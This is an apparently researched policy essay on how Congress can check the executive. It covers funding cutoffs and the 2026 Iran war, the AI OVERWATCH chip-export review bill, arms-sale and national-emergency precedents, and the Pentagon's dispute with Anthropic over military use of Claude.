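Cutting off funds is the most direct way for Congress to turn opposition into restraint, and it worked in 1973. Nixon had vetoed a spending bill that would have immediately banned combat in Cambodia. With the government close to running out of money, he accepted a compromise that delayed the ban until August 15. The final text, which Just Security quotes, barred combat "in or over Cambodia, Laos, North Vietnam, and South Vietnam". It applied to funds already appropriated under any other act as well as new ones, so the Defense Department could not continue the bombing with money it already had.

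Congress used a similar deadline for Somalia. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and President Clinton promised to withdraw US forces by March 31, 1994. Congress wrote that date into a spending law the next month, authorizing a limited mission until then and cutting off most funds afterward. A second law, in 1994, barred money for any continuous military presence after September 30, except to protect American personnel. Congress set a similar date for a relief operation around Rwanda. These laws worked and made Clinton's promise harder to break, but he had already decided to leave, so they required little of him.

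Congress had less success in 2007 against a president determined to stay in Iraq. Democrats controlled both chambers and passed a spending bill that would have forced a reduction in troops. George W. Bush vetoed it, Congress failed to override the veto, and he sent more troops as planned. Bush was in the stronger position because members were reluctant to let the money run out while soldiers were fighting.

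Opponents of the Iran war hoped that refusing money would be easier than passing a ban. A president can veto a ban, but Congress can refuse money by not passing a bill. An ordinary bill for extra funds also needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the 47 senators who had voted against the war in March could have blocked it.

The White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion on June 24, the day after the two chambers completed their resolution against the war. Zengerle (2026), in *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war*, put the military share at $67.15 billion, including $21 billion for munitions and the industrial base. According to ABC News' *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war* (2026), the main purpose was to replenish the Pentagon after the war. The request also covered aid to farmers and the response to Ebola.

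Democrats first used their leverage on a different bill, blocking a $1 trillion annual defense bill in the Senate on July 14, as ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) reported. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors military restraint, reported that they were prepared to hold it up until Congress decided whether to authorize the war.

Republicans tried to get around them with reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. On July 22 the House narrowly advanced a $95 billion package for the war and other Trump priorities, despite opposition from Democrats and some Republicans, according to AP's *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026). The package was only a blueprint that Congress would have to follow with a spending bill, and its prospects in the Senate were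 uncertain. The next day the House passed its second resolution to end the war. Evidently, enough Republicans were willing to oppose the war in a nonbinding vote but not to refuse to fund it.

Six weeks later, the Pentagon was still short of money and was also coping with a revived war (Gould, 2026, *Officer Ousters, a Cash Crunch and Iran Attacks*). The delay hurt but did not stop the fighting, because the administration wanted much of the new money to replace weapons it had already used and could keep fighting with what remained. The 1973 law, by contrast, had forbidden the activity itself, whichever funds paid for it. Withholding new money is easier for Congress because it requires no law, but it restrains a president only when existing funds and weapons run out.

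### The election and the next Congress

On November 3, 2026, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers. An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win Control of House and Senate in Midterm Rebuke to Trump* (2026) showed them with 220 House seats and 53 in the Senate, including two independents. They won Republican seats in Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Ohio, among other states. They also won Collins's seat in Maine, even though she had broken with Trump over the war.

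The war contributed to the election result, though exactly how much is unclear. Al-Monitor's *Democrats on track to win Senate control, setting up Iran war showdown* (2026) attributed the result to worries about the cost of living that voters linked to the war. An AP survey found that the state of American democracy and weariness with Trump were also among voters' main concerns. AsiaOne's *Trump defends Iran war after voters give Democrats control of Congress* (2026) reported that Trump acknowledged the war might have played a role but continued to defend it.

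This is close to the strongest political penalty American voters can impose on a president between presidential elections. Three weeks later the administration was still pursuing the war, and Senate Republicans had just defeated another resolution against it. The penalty may influence the next president more than this one, by showing how much an unauthorized war can hurt a party. If so, its effect, too, would appear only as operations that presidents decide not to launch.

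Anderson expects the new majorities to struggle as well. Democrats will be far short of the votes needed to override a veto of a separate joint resolution. Trump would find it politically hard to veto a must-pass bill like the defense budget over a limit on the war, but Democrats will not have the 60 Senate votes that such a bill needs. They will probably have to wait for a bill Trump wants and then persuade some Republicans to support the restriction.

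That route is slow and requires compromises. Republicans who will not vote to end the war might accept a ban on ground troops or an end date months away, as Barrett and Murkowski did in the spring. Any spending bill would also need to state that it does not authorize the war.

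## Could Congress review AI chip exports in time to matter?

In December 2026, opponents of the Iran war were still looking for a must-pass bill to attach their restrictions to. Opponents of selling AI chips to China seemed to have found one, because House and Senate leaders had agreed to include limits on chip exports in the annual defense authorization act. Those limits began as a bill modeled on the law for arms sales, under which the executive branch notifies Congress of a sale and then waits, usually for 30 days. Arms-sale review is a closer model for chips than the War Powers Resolution, and it has almost as long a record.

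### How officials change chip controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which civilian goods with military uses need an export license and who may receive them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles most of this work. It can rewrite the published regulations or write to a single company and require a license for a product that did not need one the day before. It can also change how it judges applications while keeping the license requirement the same.

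These decisions are hard to challenge. Section 1762 of the act exempts them from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments, and from the ordinary court review available to people harmed by most federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but such cases are harder to win.

The same section requires the department to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before it amends the regulations. The department does not have to wait for their response, and the notice does not trigger a vote. The requirement does not cover individual licenses or letters to companies.

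### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designed its H20 chip for China to perform just below the level that required an export license. According to Nvidia's later disclosure to investors, the government told it on April 9, 2025, that H20 exports to China would need a license. The administration treated this requirement as a ban, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant licenses.

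On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the measure used in the export rules, and that the government would take 25 percent. In January 2026 the bureau issued a rule under which it would review H200 license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Exporters had to attest that their Chinese customers screened out military users, and shipments of each chip could not exceed half its US sales, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* by Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer (Khawam 2026). The cap would still have let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, roughly twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

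David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, argued that the United States would keep more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American chips than if a ban pushed China to build its own. Critics replied that nobody could enforce the conditions, since a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Both positions are serious, and Congress might have chosen either. Within nine months, officials banned the H20, allowed it again and then approved a much stronger chip, all without needing Congress to agree.

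Congress had tried to intervene. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China, but negotiators left it out of that year's final defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a victory for Nvidia. Trump announced the H200 decision five days after that report.

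### The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on December 18, ten days after Trump's announcement. The bill would require a separate license for every export of a "covered integrated circuit" to a company based in a "country of concern" or to that company's foreign subsidiaries. It listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuela under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". US forces seized Maduro two weeks later, and the next version dropped Venezuela.

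The bill defines covered chips mainly by thresholds for processing performance and memory speed. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A chip is covered if it scores 4,800 or more. A chip with a lower score is also covered if it packs its performance into a small area, or if its memory speed reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 scores just under 2,400, which is too low for the processing thresholds, but it would be covered because its memory speed is almost three times the threshold.

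Before approving a license, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to send the two committees a copy of the application, with the number of chips, the final user and the license conditions. He would also have to certify that:

- enforceable safeguards ensure that the user does not and will not help a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, even indirectly;
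- the sale will not reduce the supply of such chips to American customers;
- the sale will not erode the American lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power.

The official must attach the analysis behind each certification, and the director of national intelligence can add a dissenting assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI. The department must then wait at least 30 days. If Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval in that time, the department may not issue the license.

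The Senate would consider the resolution under its fast track for arms sales, which it also uses for joint resolutions to withdraw troops. The House would give it priority only after a committee had reported it, so a hostile committee could prevent a vote by doing nothing.

These triggers leave officials much less to interpret than the word "hostilities" does, because they depend on whether a chip scores 4,800. The main weakness is an exception for products not "designed or marketed for use in data centers", which might tempt a chipmaker to sell a powerful processor as a gaming product.

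The certification could matter more than the vote. An honest official would struggle to certify that a large Chinese cloud company will never help the Chinese military, even indirectly, because Chinese law can require companies to assist the security services. A less scrupulous official could sign anyway, since the bill has no penalty for a careless certification and assigns nobody to check it. A dissent from the intelligence agencies would at least warn the committees.

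### The committee vote and the White House's objections

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Sacks had already shared a post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority, with the comment "Correct." About a dozen conservative influencers also attacked it within two days, in very similar language. Two of their posts contained the same typo, which suggests the text came from a common source. Nobody has established who organized the campaign.

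The constitutional objection is weak. As Khawam points out, the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, so it can presumably attach a 30-day wait to the authority it has delegated to the president. A joint resolution also avoids the problem in *Chadha*.

The committee's amendments made the bill much stricter. They extended the review period to 60 days during the summer recess and created a new class of "restricted" chips that the department could not license. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that this would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years. The ban also covered any chip first sold after January 1, 2026, that met the ordinary processing thresholds, to stop companies from designing around the limits as Nvidia had with the H20.

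Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill with four colleagues on April 30. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept the certification, the wait and the ban but left out the joint resolution of disapproval. Congress needs no earlier statute to pass a law against a particular sale, but without the fast track such a bill could easily fail to reach a vote.

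The table applies the two texts to chips with known or assumed specifications. The scores for real chips are calculated from Nvidia's published figures.

| Chip | Processing score | House bill as introduced | Senate companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | Review, because of its memory speed | 30-day notice |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Review | 30-day notice |
| Blackwell B200 | about 36,000 | Review | Ban |
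| Hypothetical data-center chip first sold in mid-2026 | 5,000 | Review | Ban |

### One license through the 30 days

Suppose the House's review procedure is law, and on March 1, 2027, the committees receive a certification for 50,000 H200s bound for a Chinese cloud company. The thirtieth day is March 31. Committee staff spend the first two weeks reading the analysis and arranging classified briefings. The Senate passes a resolution of disapproval on March 16, and the House passes it on March 19, far faster than Congress acted on Iran.

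The resolution reaches the president the same day. The Constitution gives him ten days to act on it, not counting Sundays, so he has until the end of March 31. He vetoes it on the morning of March 31. Congress has not enacted anything within the 30 days, so the Commerce Department can issue the license that afternoon.

To leave even one day for an override, Congress would have to deliver the resolution by March 17, the sixteenth day. If the Senate committee refused to act, supporters would have to wait ten days to force the measure out, leaving less than a week to get it through both chambers. Congress could still enact the resolution by overriding the veto in April, but some of the chips might already be in China.

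The executive branch would also choose when the review period begins. The summer extension covers a certification sent in August, but if one were sent on December 20, much of the 30-day period would fall during the holidays. And because the bill sets no minimum size for a sale, the department could send dozens of certifications in a week, and each might need its own resolution.

Veto overrides are somewhat more plausible for chip sales than for war. Republicans wrote the House bill, and opposition to chip sales has united members who agree on little else. But Republicans who vote for a review procedure in committee might not vote to block a sale that a Republican president has announced and defended.

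### What arms-sale review has achieved

The Arms Export Control Act has given Congress the same kind of review over major weapons sales since 1976. The executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before approving a sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and removed Stinger antiaircraft missiles from the package. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, so the sale went ahead, but it was smaller than Reagan had proposed.

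Congress had less effect in 2019. The law lets a president skip the waiting period in an emergency. In May the Trump administration declared one, citing Iran, and approved 22 transfers worth about $8 billion to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three in July, and the Senate fell far short of overriding him.

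Later administrations also used the emergency power. President Biden's secretary of state invoked it twice in December 2023 to send ammunition to Israel, and President Trump's did so in March 2025 for weapons worth about $4 billion. Some of these countries were fighting and could plausibly say they needed the weapons quickly. The House chip bill has no emergency exception, and Khawam defends leaving one out of the ban on the strongest chips because he sees no plausible emergency that would require the United States to rush advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

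### Do informal holds make up for the lost votes?

Defenders of arms-sale review argue that most of its effect occurs without a resolution. Before formally notifying Congress, the State Department usually shows the proposed sale to the relevant committees in confidence, typically for 20 to 40 days. Committee staff can request classified briefings and ask who will use the weapons. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally delays the formal notice while the two sides negotiate. It may change the sale or quietly drop it.

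This argument resembles the one about wars that presidents decide not to start, and it has the same difficulty, because withdrawn sales leave little public trace. It is more convincing here because holds are an established practice, which the State Department's inspector general described in 2020, and a single senior member can place one without a vote. The department tolerates holds to avoid public fights that could embarrass a foreign buyer. It also has reason to fear what Congress might do otherwise, since members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency power after the 2019 emergency.

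But a hold has no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The committee's only remedy was another resolution of disapproval.

Khawam doubts that informal holds would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose. Holds depend on officials who expect to need the committees' goodwill. The Commerce Department has less reason to seek that goodwill when the president has already announced the sale, as he did with the H200. Still, a future administration might find holds useful, and they would help Congress more than the formal vote would.

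In arms sales, the public also learns from formal notices what the government is about to approve. Chip reviews might inform the public less well, because companies' license applications are normally confidential. The committees could learn the buyer's name but not be free to publish it.

### A ban reverses the burden

The amended chip bill combines review with a direct ban, which works much like an approval requirement. A president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips would first have to persuade Congress to change the law, and Congress would not have to notice the sale, study it and vote within 30 days to stop it.

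Congress has changed export controls by statute before. In 1998 it used the annual defense authorization act to classify commercial satellites as weapons and move control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, after concerns arose that American companies were passing technology to China.

Khawam nevertheless argues for extending review to the most advanced chips instead of banning them. A ban reflects the dangers legislators see when they write it, he reasons, and can persist through inertia after circumstances change. This worry is reasonable because an advanced chip can become obsolete in a few years. The bill's sponsors partly addressed it by letting the department revise the thresholds 24 months after it sends Congress a strategy for AI, if an interagency committee approves and Congress gets 30 days' notice.

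His alternative depends heavily on administrations respecting holds. If they don't, Congress can only vote to block the export, and it has never stopped an arms sale that way. A ban's rigidity is a drawback, but Congress can reduce it by setting an expiry date. It can do little to make an unwilling administration respect a hold.

A ban still relies on the executive to obey it. If the department licensed a forbidden chip, opponents would need a plaintiff with standing and a way around the 2018 act's limits on court review. Chipmakers would have to decide whether to rely on a license that plainly violated a statute. If the ban set a numerical threshold, neither they nor the department could easily claim to have misunderstood it.

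### The defense bill and the Nvidia scandal

By the summer of 2026, supporters of the chip bill had decided to attach it to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the act by 18 votes to 9 on June 10 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). On July 14, Senator Jim Banks's office announced that he had secured a place for the chip bill in the Senate version (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

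The bill had changed considerably by the time of his summary. The ban on the most advanced chips now lasted 18 months. For less advanced chips, the department would certify to Congress that sales would not reduce American supply, break existing controls or allow unauthorized remote access. The summary did not mention a vote of disapproval. It presented the bill as support for Trump's policy, since the administration was not licensing Blackwell sales to China either.

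In late August, Semafor reported that the White House still opposed the bill and two related ones, even though conservative groups including Heritage Action had urged House leaders to keep them in the defense act. Negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's defense bill, so inclusion in the Senate's version did not guarantee that a measure would become law.

Then Nvidia became a political liability. Since 2024, Commerce Department investigators had been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes a New York Times account that relied largely on unnamed officials. According to that account, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey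 Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book," and no charges have been made public.

*Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, November 12, 2026) described lawmakers demanding new limits on chips and closer oversight of the Commerce Department.

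Congressional investigators questioned Huang on December 1. He acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China but said the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). A Republican senator asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company.

On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to add the three chip bills to the defense act, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. His was the last approval that supporters needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, described a package with these main parts:

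- a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other listed countries;
- limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers;
- a 30-day window in which Congress could block licenses for other advanced chips;
- location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips, and new restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

The 30-day window suggests some form of the House's review survived the negotiations. The review's value depends on whether it includes a fast-tracked joint resolution or only the notice and waiting period in the Senate companion. As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text. Both chambers would still have to pass it, and either Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto of the whole defense bill.

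The scandal probably made the bills harder to remove, but they predated it. The House committee had voted 42 to 2 ten months earlier, and the bills had been heading for the defense act since July. Nvidia's position had changed too. Banks reminded Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" By then Nvidia had less to lose in China. It had stopped selling licensed H200s there and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

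Reviewing licenses would not have caught the chips at the center of the scandal, because smugglers do not apply for licenses. The tracking requirement is a better way to address smuggling. The Megaspeed allegations still matter for review because Kessler's office would certify each sale to Congress. If members do not trust that office to police exports, they have little reason to trust its certifications.

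If the 18-month ban starts on enactment at the end of 2026, it will expire in mid-2028. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so he would have about half a year to license Blackwell chips, subject to whatever review the final text provides. The two-year ban in the January version would have left him only a few weeks.

### Loosening and tightening

The House bill makes officials wait only when they want to approve a sale. They could still impose a new license requirement overnight, as they did with the H20, or refuse every application. This division is sensible because officials who discover that a buyer is passing chips to a weapons laboratory need to stop shipments at once. A wrongly delayed shipment can leave a month later, but the United States is unlikely to get chips back once they have reached China.

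Some loosening would also escape review. The House text covers sales to companies from the listed countries, so officials could relax the rules for Saudi Arabia or Malaysia without telling Congress anything new. It also exempts approved American cloud companies from needing a license to install advanced chips in most other countries, provided they keep ownership and control. A Chinese company might then rent those chips remotely, a gap the December package is supposed to narrow.

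Tightening export controls can also do harm. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and parts after the April 2025 order, and the administration changed its mind in July. A government could use the same power to punish a company or gain leverage in a trade negotiation, and the House bill would not require it to justify the order. Congress could let the order take effect immediately but require officials to explain it to the two committees within a few days, which would add a check without slowing the response to a real emergency. The order could then lapse after a fixed period unless the department replaced it with a formal rule that gave its reasons.

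## Could Congress check emergency orders to AI companies?

Officials can tighten chip exports overnight, and a president could issue a compute directive to companies inside the United States almost as fast. The president would most likely use statutes that Congress wrote with factories, sanctions and telephone lines in mind, and under some of them Congress would get very little warning.

### The powers a president could use

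The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without a declared emergency. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other work when national defense calls for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An agency could use this power to make a cloud company run a defense project first, leaving fewer chips for an AI developer that rents from the same company.

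Ordering a developer to stop training would be harder to justify, because Title I is meant to get things made. Government lawyers could argue that it also covers the allocation of "materials, services, and facilities", and that a data center is a facility. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A company that obeys is protected if its other customers sue over delays caused by the order.

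The president does not have to tell Congress about an individual Title I order, but generally has to notify the banking committees of a shortage before paying companies to expand production under Title III. Congress also once had a joint committee dedicated to the act, but it stopped operating in 1977, according to testimony by Levin (2025) of the Congressional Research Service.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. This power would cover an American cloud company renting processors to a Chinese customer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained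 powerful models. The act mostly doesn't cover an American company training a model for itself on its own chips.

IEEPA's duties resemble those of the War Powers Resolution. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance", the same wording as the 1973 law, then report immediately and every six months afterward. The act also exempts "informational materials" from control. Judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, and a company that publishes its models might try the same argument.

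Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the most drastic of these laws and fits AI least well. It lets the president close or take over facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. That might cover cutting a data center's network connections, but training a model is more computation than communication. The section also lets Congress end the president's control early by concurrent resolution, but that power is probably unconstitutional under *Chadha*.

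| Power | Possible use on AI | What the president must do first | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Make a cloud company serve a defense agency first | Find that national defense requires it | None for a single order |
| Defense Production Act, information powers | Make developers report large training runs | Define the purpose of the inquiry | None |
| IEEPA | Stop the rental of chips to a foreign customer | Declare an emergency over a foreign threat | Consultation where possible, an immediate report, six-monthly updates |
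| Communications Act, section 706 | Close or take over a data center's network links | Proclaim a war or threat of war | Only the public proclamation |
| Informal request | Ask a company to pause research | Nothing | None |

### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. When Congress first renewed the act, in 1953, it did not extend the president's powers to requisition property and set prices.

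Recent renewals of the Defense Production Act have been short. It lapsed in October 2025, and a law passed that November extended it to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense authorization act then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

Public evidence since that date suggests, but doesn't prove, that Congress extended the Defense Production Act again. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) says the administration announced plans on October 8 for up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries. That would be odd if officials thought the power had lapsed, though they might have been relying on earlier commitments. Congress had also passed a stopgap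 funding law in September that extended some unrelated authorities to December 11, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). If that law also extended the Defense Production Act, lawmakers face another deadline within days.

Members of both parties have proposed a longer renewal. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) in the House in March with two other Republicans and two Democrats. In June he offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). A renewal bill is a good place to require notice of compute directives, because a president who wants to keep the powers has a reason to sign it.

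Some parts of the act never expire, including one that lets the government bring companies together to make voluntary agreements for national defense, with some protection from antitrust law. Trump used it in June 2026 to address shortages in weapons production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). A future president might use it to get AI companies to agree to a common limit on training, even while the act's temporary parts have lapsed.

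### The reporting order of 2023

A president has used the Defense Production Act on AI developers once. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the act's information-gathering powers to require companies to report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful models. Companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the finished models and how they protected them, and share safety test results.

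The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if it had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

At that theoretical maximum, a cluster would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, and at 40 percent of it the run would take about 29 days. A company could start and finish such a run well within a 60-day limit modeled on the War Powers Resolution, and a much larger cluster could finish in a week. A notice sent when training ends would therefore be of little use to a legislature that wanted a say in whether the run went ahead.

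Critics said Biden had stretched a law about production to cover regulation. No developer challenged this use of the law in court, perhaps because the reports took so little work. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the rule was final.

Congress had no part in this. The reports went to the executive branch, which did not have to pass them on to Congress, and a new president could end the duty by signing an order. Congress would need to put a reporting duty in a statute for it to outlast a change of president.

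### Emergencies that Congress was supposed to review

IEEPA requires a declared emergency, so orders under it are also subject to the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which has a longer record than any law on AI. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with a framework much like the recently passed War Powers Resolution. A president who declares an emergency must notify Congress, publish the declaration and name the statutory powers being invoked. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and every six months each chamber must meet to consider a vote on ending it.

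The annual expiry has done little to end emergencies, because a president can renew one by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress. Presidents have declared more than 80 emergencies under the act, and dozens remain in force. President Carter declared the oldest of these in November 1979, over the seizure of American hostages in Iran. His successors have renewed it every year, so each chamber should have considered ending it about 94 times.

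Neither chamber voted on ending any emergency until 2019. In 1987, in a case about the trade embargo on Nicaragua, a federal appeals court held that an emergency continues even if Congress never holds its six-monthly meeting to consider ending it. The law therefore gave members a chance to vote but imposed no consequence for ignoring it.

Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution. After *Chadha*, it switched to a joint resolution in 1985, so the president can veto any attempt to end one. The table shows the main votes since 2019.

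| Date | Emergency | House | Senate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2019 | Border wall | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it; House override failed |
| September 2019 | Border wall | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it; Senate override failed |
| February–March 2023 | Covid-19 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it |
| April 2025 | Canada tariffs | No vote | 51–48 | Stalled in the House |
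| April 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | No vote | 49–49 | Failed |
| October 2025 | Brazil tariffs | No vote | 52–48 | Stalled in the House |
| October 2025 | Canada tariffs | No vote | 50–46 | Stalled in the House |
| October 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | No vote | 51–47 | Stalled in the House |
| February 2026 | Canada tariffs | 219–211 | No vote before the Supreme Court ruled | Overtaken by the ruling |

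Trump declared the border emergency in February 2019 to build a wall after Congress had refused most of the money for it. Twelve Republican senators voted to end the emergency, far more than have ever opposed the Iran war, but the House fell 38 votes short of overriding his veto. Congress has succeeded in ending only the Covid emergency, which Biden was already planning to end a month later.

In February 2025, the Senate also voted 52 to 47 to keep in place an energy emergency that Trump had justified partly by the electricity new technology would need. That is the closest Congress has come to voting on an emergency about AI infrastructure.

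### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He declared emergencies over the trade deficit and over drugs entering from Canada, Mexico and China, among other things. Senators could force votes on ending the emergencies, and a few Republicans joined the Democrats to win most of those votes.

House leaders blocked such a vote in their chamber. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions on the February tariff emergencies. It later adopted a similar rule for the worldwide tariffs and extended the suspension of the count through January 2026. When leaders tried to extend it again in February, three Republicans helped defeat the attempt, and the House voted the next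 day to end the Canada emergency.

On February 20, 2026, nine days after that vote and before any tariff resolution had reached the president, the Supreme Court struck down all the IEEPA tariffs. The Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. The challengers included an Illinois educational toy company and a New York wine importer, both of which had to pay the tariffs or pass them on.

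The Court did more to check the tariffs than a year of votes in Congress had, but it did not review Trump's emergency declarations. It decided only what the statute allowed a president to do once an emergency existed. By then, importers had paid well over $100 billion in tariffs. Trump announced a replacement tariff the same day under a different statute, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

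An AI company ordered to stop training could make the same argument as the importers. None of the laws in the first table mentions training, and three of the six justices in the majority wanted clear authorization from Congress for a power of such economic importance. The government would answer that judges should defer more on national security than on trade. Its case would be much easier if it relied on a power IEEPA plainly includes, such as blocking a foreign customer's access to chips.

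### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sells to the military but bars the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use. If it refused, the company risked losing its government contract, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

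Officials at the meeting also threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software anyway, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the second threat as a way to make Anthropic give up its limits on Claude's use.

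The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that whether the act would have allowed this depends on exactly what the government demanded. Title I most clearly covers a company that already sells a product and has to fill the government's orders first. A demand for the same model under a contract without restrictions goes further. Making Anthropic retrain Claude to do things it had taught the model to refuse would go further still, since the company would have to create something it had never offered anyone.

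The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of carrying out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. The administration used the label as the legal basis for a plan to cut all ties with the company. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

On March 26, 30 days after the ultimatum, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the Pentagon's measures while the case continued. She called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). But on April 8, the appeals court in Washington left the other designation in place while it considered the case. It did accept that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to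 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on the merits. Justice Department lawyers had argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that she also saw a contradiction in the Pentagon's threats, because days before officials called Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential.

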